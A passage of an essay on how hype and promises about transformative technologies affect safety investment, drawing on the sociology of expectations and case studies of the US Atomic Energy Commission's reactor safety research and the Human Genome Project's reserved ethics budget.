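# How promises about transformative technology affect investment in AI safety

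## How technological promises work and how they can reach safety budgets

A promissory narrative is a story about what a technology will do, told to win money, permission or support now. Joly gives two examples in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*. In the 1980s, promoters of genetically modified crops presented them as the solution to world hunger. In December 2004, a US under-secretary of commerce told a conference that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, could feed the hungry, let the blind see and reduce pollution, and that halting it would be unethical. The most prominent promise today concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) replays a conversation in which Elon Musk expected AI "smarter than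 any human" by the following year at the latest.

Promises about transformative technology influence how large sums are invested, and this has some effect on safety investment, which includes the money, computing power, staff and regulatory capacity devoted to finding and reducing a technology's harms. A promise could raise or lower that investment, and there are plausible mechanisms for both.

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how claims about the future shape what people fund and build. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe its method as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. The analyst asks who makes a forecast, who believes it, and what funding and work it leads to, rather than whether it will come true. Researchers in this field have mostly studied the technologies themselves, so applying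 their work to AI safety requires some inference.

### Why a field without products needs a promise

Unlike a company with a working product, a field that is still in the laboratory has nothing for buyers to try, yet it has to pay for staff and equipment for years. Brown and Michael found promises especially important at this stage, when nobody has shown that the technology is useful but investors have to keep paying. Joly points out that publicly funded fields need promises too, because they compete with each other for money and a new technology has to displace older ones that already work.

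According to Joly, a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. Legitimacy means a good reason for people to give up other options and accept an uncertain course. Promoters supply it by tying the technology to a problem that everyone recognises and by adding urgency, usually by describing a race in which latecomers get nothing. Credibility depends on the promoters' past record, their allies, and above all the support of specialists in the field. Promoters also gain credibility by citing apparent laws of progress such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If progress follows a law, there seems little point in debating it. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) likewise describes promises as devices that make a new technology appear necessary.

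*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), a comparison of hybrid and fuel-cell cars, found that actors have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure. A hybrid car can use existing filling stations, but a hydrogen car is of little use without a hydrogen network, which nobody will build unless they expect the cars to succeed.

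### From promise to requirement

The central model in the field, now known as the promise-requirement cycle, comes from *Promising technology* (1993), the doctoral thesis of the Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente. Van Lente argued that once others accept a promise, it becomes a requirement that the people who made it have to meet.

Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, went through the whole sequence in Britain. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) reports interviews with members of the body that regulated it. The initial, broad promise was a limitless supply of organs. Support followed from the drug company Novartis, which financed the British firm Imutran, and from the authorities, which permitted primate experiments that were among the most severe allowed under UK law. The promise then became a set of requirements, the most pressing of which was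 to overcome hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ. One regulator recalled the belief that after this step "it would all be plain sailing". The animal studies served as milestones, and their results were poor.

When a promise falls short, its makers can try to repair it by explaining the delay, adjusting the goal or producing new evidence. Backers will often tolerate a shortfall for a while, but they may also withdraw. In xenotransplantation, the repair consisted largely of repeating the original promise, until Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Brown, drawing on van Lente, argues that such endings are so abrupt because advocates have to speak more confidently as doubts grow in order to keep their backers. The gap between claims and results widens until the advocates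 can no longer sustain the effort.

*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes repeated rounds in which a vague picture of a possible world leads to more specific functions, then to funding and a research project. According to the paper, the distance between the promise and the actual work may shrink during these rounds, but does not always.

The important stage for safety is when someone writes the requirements. A promise of cheap organs leads more naturally to a requirement that the organs survive in the patient than to a requirement that researchers check whether animal diseases could pass to people. Someone who controls the funding or the permit has to ask for that check.

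### What expectations do, and for whom

In van Lente's account, expectations have three functions. They confer legitimacy, so a research director can defend spending on something unproven. They give direction, because engineers who share a picture of the goal can decide which problems to work on first. They also coordinate, since each party can plan on the others doing their part. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) lists much the same functions in its description of a project on fuel cells.

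Coordination can weaken safety oversight. Brown describes the groups that form around a promise as networks of mutual obligation that include regulators as well as innovators, investors and consumers. A regulator who has planned on the success of a technology will find it hard to delay that technology. Joly sees the same difficulty when government agencies advocate a promise while remaining responsible for the public interest.

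*Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) analyses hydrogen and fuel cells by distinguishing enactors, who build and promote a technology, from selectors, who judge the promises and decide what to fund or permit. In AI, the enactors are mainly the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors, business customers and legislators are selectors. Governments can be both when they finance a technology and also regulate it.

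Selectors usually know less than enactors about the state of the work. In Brown's interviews, xenotransplantation seemed "just around the corner" to policy actors at some distance from the basic research. This matters for safety budgets because the people who set them are often furthest from the research.

### Hype, disappointment and survival

Hype is a rapid, collective rise in expectations and attention around a technology, whether or not the claims prove true. Disappointment is the fall in expectations, and often in funding, when promised results do not arrive on time. A field often survives the failure of one of its projects because people hold expectations at three levels: specific ones about a project or product, more general ones about a technological field, and very broad ones about what society will need. The very broad expectations tend to last longest.

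Stationary fuel cells, which supply heat and power to buildings, show that expectations can fall at one level and hold at another. Press attention in the German-speaking countries peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* alone published 120 articles on fuel cells. The following year, Siemens and several utilities gave up a joint plan to combine a one-megawatt fuel cell with a small gas turbine, because no such turbine was on the market. Expectations of the field fell, but work on the technology continued largely as before because the broader case for cleaner and less centralised energy still held and the field by then had its own conferences and public programmes.

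The wider hydrogen community did worse. According to Bakker and Budde in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, after ten years of hype it was short of research funding, especially private funding, and convinced that it was suffering the consequences of its own overpromising. According to *Technological hype and disappointment*, the damage occurred mostly where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) found that organisations involved in stationary fuel cells also reacted differently to the same events.

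If safety programmes behave like research programmes in this respect, those based on a statute or a standing budget line should survive a fall in expectations better than those that depend on a donor's or an executive's current enthusiasm. This is an extrapolation from energy research and has not been established.

The failure of one technology can also lead people to question the wider field. Joly writes that when gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, failed to deliver, academics and the US Food and Drug Administration began to reassess the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

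### The hype cycle and its critics

Many people know these ups and downs from the hype cycle, a chart by the consultancy Gartner. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* dates the chart to 1995, when Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn noticed that new technologies tended to attract a burst of press coverage, fade, and reappear a year or two later. Gartner now divides the curve into five phases. An "innovation trigger" brings publicity, often before any usable product exists. Early success stories then carry the technology to a "peak of inflated expectations", and failed trials send it into a "trough of disillusionment". Technologies that survive climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner places each technology on the curve, and companies use the chart to decide when to invest.

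The curve has a weak record as a description of what technologies do. In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of the annual charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." The digest of his lessons in *Worth Reading* (2020) notes that many technologies die, while others make progress when nobody is looking. Technologies that die leave the chart, so the ones that remain will seem to confirm the curve.

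Academic comparisons support this. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that hype patterns vary a lot. Writers on the hype cycle also disagree about what its vertical axis measures. Some call it visibility without defining the word, and others count newspaper articles.

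Joly's objection, that the chart makes disillusionment look natural, bears more directly on safety. If every technology passes through a trough, nobody has to answer for having promised too much, and there is little to learn from asking why a particular promise failed. Defenders of the chart reply that managers know technologies stray from the curve and use it as a rough guide to timing. That may be true, but it does not answer Joly's point about accountability. Using the chart for timing is also a reason to study how it influences investment, since announcing that a technology has entered the trough can itself affect whether people fund it.

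### Does it matter whether the hype is false?

Many critics treat hype as deception, or at least as a distortion that harms others. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses economic data to argue that many celebrated technologies are seriously over-hyped, which has led to record start-up losses and neglected alternatives. Two of Hendrix's guests go further. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist, treats hype as a tool the powerful use for ideological control. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that when technology executives talk about AI's dangers and possibilities, they make its arrival seem inevitable, so the state appears to have no choice but to adapt.

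Other sociologists prefer to study hype without assuming that it is true or false. They borrow this principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, where it means explaining accepted and rejected theories in the same way. Their main argument is that funders have to decide before the evidence exists, and the worth of some technologies only becomes clear after people have refined them in use or adopted them in large numbers. An exaggerated claim may attract the investment that later makes it true, or it may produce a bubble. Researchers can only tell which by studying the particular case, and they won't do that if they have already decided whether the claim is true.

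Someone who declines to judge a promise can end up retelling the promoters' story, particularly if they choose cases where the technology succeeded. The approach can also be too lenient on people who knew their claims were false.

Symmetry is the better starting point for studying how promises affect budgets, because a promise can attract money whether or not it is sound. Novartis paid for xenotransplantation because it believed the promise, and it would have done the same had the promise been sound. Whether a promise was true matters later, when judging whether safety money went to hazards that turned out to be real. Risk claims can be treated the same way. A risk claim states that a technology may cause a given harm, with or without an estimate of how likely it is. Like a promise, it is about the future and can attract funds before anyone can check it. Critics can also exaggerate what a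 technology can do by taking its promoters at their word, a habit the historian Lee Vinsel named "criti-hype".

### Five ways a promise can change safety investment

Safety benefits most when a promise enlarges a field's total budget and safety receives a share of the increase. Joly observes that in the United States and Europe, the promotion of nanotechnology came with attention to its ethical, legal and social aspects, partly because of what had happened to biotechnology. A funder can guarantee the share through a set-aside, a fixed portion of a research budget reserved for safety, ethics or social effects. The guarantee depends on accurate accounting, because relabelling, which means counting loosely related work as safety research, can fill a quota without reducing any harm.

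With crowding out, by contrast, safety loses money, staff or time because a promised product or deadline takes priority. Brown argues that the need for eye-catching visions of a genomic future affects both how governments allocate revenue and how well they guard against risk. Such visions can weaken protection against risk because most regulators weigh present harm against future benefit, so exaggerating the benefit makes more harm seem acceptable. One member of the xenotransplantation body thought this had happened with the primate experiments, in which the harm to animals was "often underplayed" and the potential benefits "grossly overestimated".

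Promises can also make danger credible, because a technology powerful enough to transform medicine or industry is also powerful enough to do great damage. In Brown's account, claims of risk and opportunity inflate one another. Nanotechnology's promise of control over matter, for example, came with fears of "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it. Joly notes that the controversy drew attention to the field, but to questions only loosely related to its researchers' work. Fears raised in this way can bring money to safety work but direct it to the wrong hazard.

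When a promise fails, people may stop believing warnings about the technology as well as claims about its benefits. Brown quotes a prediction by the legal scholar Timothy Caulfield that, if the hype about genomics continued, "the public will soon stop listening". Caulfield was worried about support for research, but it is reasonable to infer that warnings could suffer too, since a missed date discredits any warning based on the same forecast as the promise. Someone who predicts catastrophe from a machine due in ten years will find it harder to raise money if the machine has not arrived by then.

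Finally, safety can itself become a promise. Promoters of genetic engineering presented it as cleaner and more precise than conventional plant breeding, relying on a picture of genes that, according to Joly, is now widely considered inaccurate. Control has become a selling point in AI as well. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) recommended security and privacy programmes to business leaders alongside autonomous AI. On the page for its latest AI chart, Gartner puts control ahead of capability in the headline and calls control layers a leadership priority. According to the same page, 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and more than 60% expect to do so within two years. A market of that size could pay for a good deal of useful safety engineering, but it also rewards companies for appearing to provide control, which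 costs less than providing it.

Several of these effects can occur at once in the same field. A promise may bring in new money for safety research while shortening the time available for testing, and a budget total will show only the new money.

### How to tell whether a promise caused the change

Researchers need to decide how to measure a change in safety investment before looking for its causes. Suppose a field has a budget of 100, of which 5 goes to safety. A successful promise triples the budget to 300, and safety now receives 9. Safety spending has almost doubled, but its share has fallen from 5% to 3%, so an advocate and a critic can both cite correct figures. The amount better indicates how much safety work can be done, while the share better indicates the field's priorities. If the technology has also become three times as hazardous, neither figure is reassuring, because safety spending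 has grown less than the hazard.

Either number might change for reasons unrelated to a promise. An accident can frighten a legislature into action. Governments and companies also spend more on most things, including safety, when they have more money. Three kinds of evidence help to separate these explanations.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a narrative caused a budget to rise, the narrative should have spread before the rise, and the rise should have come before any accident that could explain it equally well. Researchers have to allow for budget cycles, because a legislature that accepts a promise in one year may not vote the money until the next. Even if the events happened in the expected order, a technical breakthrough may have caused both the promise and the budget increase.

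An analyst can get closer to a decision by looking at the reasons given for it. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* examined whether, and how, German policy measures between 1994 and 2011 referred to expectations about fuel cells. An analyst can study safety budgets the same way, by checking whether budget justifications, hearing transcripts and board papers cite the promise, an accident or a legal duty. Because people sometimes justify a decision with reasons other than the ones they acted on, a reason written before the decision, in a document not meant for publication, is stronger evidence than one from a press release.

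The third kind of evidence is a comparison with a less promoted field. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* offers a model, because hybrid and fuel-cell cars belong to the same industry but differ in how much their makers needed to raise expectations. A test for safety would compare a heavily promoted technology with a less promoted one of similar hazard, in the same country and years. General wealth should raise safety spending in both, so if spending changes only in the promoted field, the promise is a more likely cause. Good pairs are hard to find because the technologies that attract the largest promises tend to need the most capital and new infrastructure, which may affect safety spending regardless of the promises.

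## Nuclear power: one agency for promotion and safety, 1954 to 1979

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 mainly to make nuclear weapons, became the chief promoter of civilian nuclear power in the 1950s. In 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told science writers that the next generation would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted fast and safe travel, much longer lives, and an end to regional famines. He said that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he was making his as a private person.

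Strauss did not say where the electricity would come from. His defenders, notably in a 1980 article from the industry's Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, and could not name it because the AEC's fusion programme was secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Staff suggestions for the speech concerned fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which is how all commercial reactors work. A few days later a radio interviewer asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1955 he called fusion a very distant prospect.

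Critics have used the phrase ever since as shorthand for the industry's broken promises. The chairman of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute complained in 2003 that it had "plagued" nuclear power from the early days, and Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, noted that opponents were still quoting it. Utilities rejected the claim at the time. One utility's president called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. There is little sign that the speech itself brought in any money, and other promises did more to shape the AEC's budget.

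### A duty to promote and a duty to protect

The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the sense of urgency to a fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union and a wish to show that the atom had peaceful uses. One AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Joly found that promoters used this kind of argument to make a promise look legitimate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards.

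Congress soon pressed the AEC to keep the promise. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, was impatient with its progress, and in 1956 two members introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. The bill failed narrowly. Strauss wanted private companies to build the plants, so the AEC tried to write safety rules that would not deter them. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the new industry could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

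The first serious conflict between the two duties came in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A breeder turns the common form of uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it uses. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reported internally that there was too little information to be confident the plant could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating the plant. During their discussion, Commissioner Harold Vance said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important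 program". This is unusually direct evidence of a promise affecting a safety decision, because Vance gave this reason to his colleagues before the vote.

In October 1966, two of the Enrico Fermi plant's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Metal that the builders had installed as a safety measure had come loose and blocked the coolant. Radiation stayed within the plant.

### The accident study and the insurance limit

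Companies also wanted protection against the cost of an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, more than any other American industry could obtain, but executives thought this was too little. A General Electric manager told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without a government scheme his company would stop work on a plant it was already building.

The same year, an AEC study known as WASH-740 examined what could happen if a large part of a reactor's radioactive gases escaped into the air. The AEC had no satisfactory way to estimate how likely such an accident was. Congress nevertheless passed the Price-Anderson Act that August, adding $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of private cover. The AEC had at first opposed naming a limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the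 $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited cover.

The act gave investors a definite figure for a risk that nobody had managed to quantify, so companies could go ahead without waiting for research that might have quantified it. It also had benefits for safety. It provided compensation for victims, and Anderson used the bill to make the Advisory Committee a statutory body and to require public hearings on reactors and publication of the committee's reports on licence applications. The AEC disliked these additions but accepted them to save the insurance scheme.

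### Bigger reactors and a delayed experiment

Reactor orders rose sharply after 1963, when General Electric agreed to supply a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. Westinghouse followed with similar offers. Both companies lost heavily on these contracts, but utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many were designed to produce 800 megawatts or more, although operating experience was limited to plants of up to about 200 megawatts. The AEC's regulatory staff could not keep up. It grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew roughly sevenfold.

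Almost all the new plants were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core, where the fuel is held. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the nuclear reaction stops, but the fuel's radioactivity still produces enough heat to melt the fuel. Experts trusted the containment building around a small reactor to hold the radioactive material in. They were less sure about large reactors, so safety came to depend on emergency core cooling systems, which flood the core with water after a pipe breaks.

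In 1966 the Advisory Committee drafted a letter calling for vigorous research into both emergency cooling and core melting. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official but independently written history, describes how the AEC's commissioners persuaded the committee to withhold the letter. They feared that it would mislead the public, and Glenn Seaborg, by then the chairman, also worried about its effect on the industry. He offered a task force to study the problem instead. Its report, published in October 1967, conceded that a melted core might break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. The AEC released the report with a press notice that omitted its findings.

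The main experiment was to be the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, at the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho. Engineers would build a small reactor, break a coolant pipe and record what happened. Construction began in 1964, and the builders expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect to run the nuclear tests before late 1974. Meanwhile, the regulators who needed the results had no research budget of their own and kept approving plants.

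### Money for the breeder

From late 1964, Milton Shaw ran the AEC division that paid for both reactor development and reactor safety research. Shaw, a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover of the nuclear navy, was a forceful manager who believed strongly in the breeder reactor. His superiors also believed in it. Seaborg called the breeder "a priority national goal" that would bring an essentially unlimited energy supply, and the Joint Committee's chairman called it "indispensable".

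Walker found that the AEC had spent more than $30 million a year on light-water safety research in the mid-1960s, but only about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. Cochran, in a study of the breeder programme, gives official figures for federal research on nuclear fission as a whole, in millions of dollars:

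| Fiscal year | Breeder | Other civilian nuclear power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 132.5 | 144.6 | 277.1 |
| 1970 | 144.3 | 109.1 | 253.4 |
| 1971 | 167.9 | 97.7 | 265.6 |
| 1972 | 237.4 | 90.7 | 328.1 |
| 1973 | 261.5 | 94.8 | 356.3 |

Breeder spending almost doubled in four years, while spending on everything else fell by about a third. The second column covers much more than safety, so it shows only the general direction of safety spending.

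Some people also complained that Shaw's office was not spending all of its safety money on safety. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, calculated that between 1965 and 1968 the office diverted or left unspent $12 million, 8.5% of what Congress had voted for reactor safety research. The figure appears in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), the online copy of a chapter written soon after these events by authors who sided with the AEC's critics.

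### The failed tests and the 1972 hearings

In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of that water ran out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. The result showed that the computer programs used to design and approve such systems could not be relied on to predict what would happen. It did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model had one cooling loop and commercial plants have two to four.

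The tests also showed how small the research effort had become. When Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review of the problem, asked for help from Idaho, he learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT there were about to lose their jobs. Technicians had already dismantled the test model, and there was no money to rebuild it. Seaborg made what Walker calls an unprecedented telephone call to the White House budget office to ask for more safety money, and received an extra $2 million. One of his senior officials thought the AEC needed $30 million or $40 million.

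The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. These required, among other things, that the metal cladding around the fuel stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had seen fuel rods swell and rupture at temperatures hundreds of degrees lower. The AEC cancelled their experiments, also in June.

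Opponents of individual plants began to challenge the interim rules in licensing hearings. To avoid arguing the same point in every case, the AEC held national hearings, which opened in January 1972 and took up 135 days over the next year and a half. The lead questioner for the opponents was often Dan Ford, an economist in his twenties working with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own staff and contractors:

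- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who assessed reactor safety systems for the AEC's regulators, had told their superiors before the rules came out that emergency cooling was not well enough understood to serve as a basis for licensing. Colmar called the rules "a triumph of hope over reason". The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearings began.
- Philip Rittenhouse, whose fuel-rod experiments at Oak Ridge the AEC had cancelled, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.
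- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor, testified that Shaw's office removed discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He believed it wanted to avoid public inquiries about safety. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and said that reports should contain facts and avoid speculation.

When Shaw himself testified, he defended the interim rules but could not name the documents he had relied on.

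In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still going on, the AEC told its local licensing boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with 17 plants. The hearings made the final rules, issued in December 1973, only a little stricter than the interim ones. They had more effect on who controlled safety research. In May 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took that research away from Shaw and gave it to a new Division of Reactor Safety Research. Shaw left the AEC soon afterwards.

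### The breeder, the budget or engineering confidence

The promise of the breeder may have crowded out safety research. A former employee of the Los Alamos laboratory, writing in Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, blames Shaw's focus on the breeder for lasting harm to safety. Another explanation is that money was short and the engineers sincerely thought existing reactors were safe enough.

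The Vietnam War and new social programmes strained the federal budget, and in 1967 the Johnson administration told agencies to cut 10% from spending already allocated. The Bureau of the Budget also asked why safety research should keep growing if the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. But a general shortage of money should have affected the breeder too. In fiscal 1970, breeder spending rose by nearly $12 million while other fission spending fell by more than $35 million, a net fall of almost $24 million.

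The safety budget shows a similar pattern. According to Walker, the Bureau did not insist on cutting it but refused the large increases the AEC wanted. Safety research on light-water reactors, which utilities were building, still lost at least $7 million a year. By 1970, safety research on the breeder, which nobody could yet sell, had grown to about that amount, and much of the money seems to have moved there.

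Engineering confidence better explains some of what happened. Shaw thought that high standards and reliable backup systems would prevent a meltdown, so he saw little point in paying to study one. Manufacturers agreed, and complained that the AEC spent too much on accidents that would almost never happen. Their confidence was probably genuine, but the Advisory Committee and many of the scientists who did the experiments did not share it. Commercial success also contributed to this confidence. Utilities ordered about a hundred light-water reactors between 1965 and 1970, and an Idaho National Laboratory history records that Shaw and others felt the technology had passed to industry, leaving the government free to concentrate on the breeder. The orders showed that utilities expected the reactors to be profitable, but were little evidence that the emergency cooling worked.

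Several causes of LOFT's delay had nothing to do with the breeder. The designers had to adapt the reactor to a new type of fuel cladding, and in 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of the experiment from observing a meltdown to testing emergency cooling. Shaw thought the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, was managing the project badly. He also demanded parts of such high quality that some suppliers refused to bid. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main reason for the delay. Crowding out therefore explains how the AEC divided its research money, but it explains the delay much less convincingly.

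### The break-up of the AEC and the Rasmussen study

People had suggested separating promotion from regulation since the dispute over the Lake Erie breeder. The Joint Committee's staff advised against it at the time, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. By the early 1970s critics who wanted the separation for the sake of safety were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and the industry wanted change for its own reasons. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 partly because it might speed up nuclear power. The act gave development to the Energy Research and Development Administration and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

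The NRC inherited a study of how likely a severe accident was, a question WASH-740 had left open. The AEC had commissioned it in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If analysts know how often each part fails, they can estimate how often the whole system will. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that the risk from nuclear power was very small compared with the risks from fires, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and other familiar hazards.

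Critics inside and outside the NRC replied that the study had missed many ways an accident could happen, and that the data did not support the comparisons in its executive summary. In March 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had set fire to cable insulation, and the fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. An event like this could disable all the backup systems at once, so a study that omits such events and treats the systems' failures as independent will underestimate the risk. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the executive summary.

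### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident.

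The AEC had spent years arguing about the sudden break of a large pipe, and its research had concentrated on that kind of accident. Three Mile Island began instead with a small fault that the operators made much worse. More money for the pipe-break tests might not have prevented it. Manufacturers had been partly right to complain that those tests dealt with unrealistic accidents.

Research on melting fuel might have helped more once the accident was under way. The NRC's chairman feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel could explode, and about 144,000 people left the area before the agency established that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. Experts had been asking since at least 1964 about the hydrogen released when hot fuel cladding reacts with steam, and the Advisory Committee had pressed for work on core melting since 1966. Such work would plausibly have shortened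 the confusion.

The accident made critics more credible, because they had long argued, contrary to the industry's assurances, that no plant so complicated could be foolproof. In one poll, opponents of building more plants outnumbered supporters for the first time.

Walker and Wellock describe broad changes in oversight afterwards. The NRC tightened operator training and licensing, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. It stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It also set up an office to study problems at working plants, after finding that similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere and nobody had passed on the information. It expanded its research to cover small equipment failures, damaged fuel and hydrogen.

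## Human genetics: a reserved share for ethics and a death in a gene therapy trial

The broadest improvements in nuclear power oversight came after an accident, whereas the Human Genome Project had money to study its social effects from the start. The project, an international effort to map and sequence human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, led the American part with the Department of Energy. NIH also funded and reviewed early gene therapy trials, and it weakened its review during the 1990s.

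### A share of the genome budget

The project's supporters needed billions of dollars from Congress. *The Human Genome Project*, a history of federal decisions between 1986 and 1990, describes the budget request as the first time they had to justify the work to people outside the science agencies. They promised a far better understanding of human biology and disease, but the same knowledge could also do harm. Eugenics movements had given American states a rationale for mass sterilisation and had inspired the Holocaust, and genetic tests might give employers and insurers new reasons to reject people.

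James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first director of the NIH part of the project. When a reporter asked him about these problems at a press conference in October 1988, he said he would spend part of the budget on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, a phrase soon shortened to ELSI. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that grew out of Watson's office, quotes Jean McEwen, who later directed the programme, as writing that it began "almost as an afterthought".

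*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces how the pledge became law. NIH started with 3% of its genome budget and planned to reach 5% within three years, which it did in 1991. The Energy Department had no such plan until a hearing in 1989, when Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that reserving the money would signal whether the department was "really taken seriously". The department then committed 3%. In June 1993 Congress required NIH to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its genome budget on the project's ethical and legal issues. NIH had been spending at that rate for two years, so the law mainly protected an existing practice.

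Watson made the pledge while the project was still seeking funding, and no accident had forced him to. The promise of the genome is therefore a likely cause of the new spending. The history of eugenics helps explain why the money went to ethics and law.

The NIH programme received $1.57 million in fiscal 1990. By the end of fiscal 1999 it had spent more than $58 million, and the Energy Department had spent $18.2 million. The NIH programme's annual funding reached $18.9 million in 2016 and $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). NHGRI applies the 5% share to the research it funds at universities and other outside institutions. Its budget for that research grew from $391 million in 2018 to $437 million in 2021, and ethics funding rose with it, from $21 million to $23 million.

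A fixed share therefore meant the programme did not have to argue for an increase each year. The programme also outlasted the project, whereas the Energy Department's programme, which the 1993 law did not cover, eventually closed. This fits the pattern in energy research, where work with a standing legal or institutional basis survived disappointment better. The comparison is loose, though, because the department's programme was always smaller and had a staff of one in 2000.

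Other governments adopted the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government gave €189 million to genomics and earmarked 4% of it for ethical, legal and social questions. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology reserved between 2% and 5%. Advocates later proposed similar shares for nanotechnology in the United States and for AI.

### What the money bought

Most of the money went to university researchers. Hoke's *Active and Recently Completed NIH ELSI Research Projects* lists early projects, including a study of how much couples wanted to know about their risk of having a child with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. By September 1991 NIH had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. It has since paid for research centres and for training, which took about $4 million of the $22 million budget in 2020.

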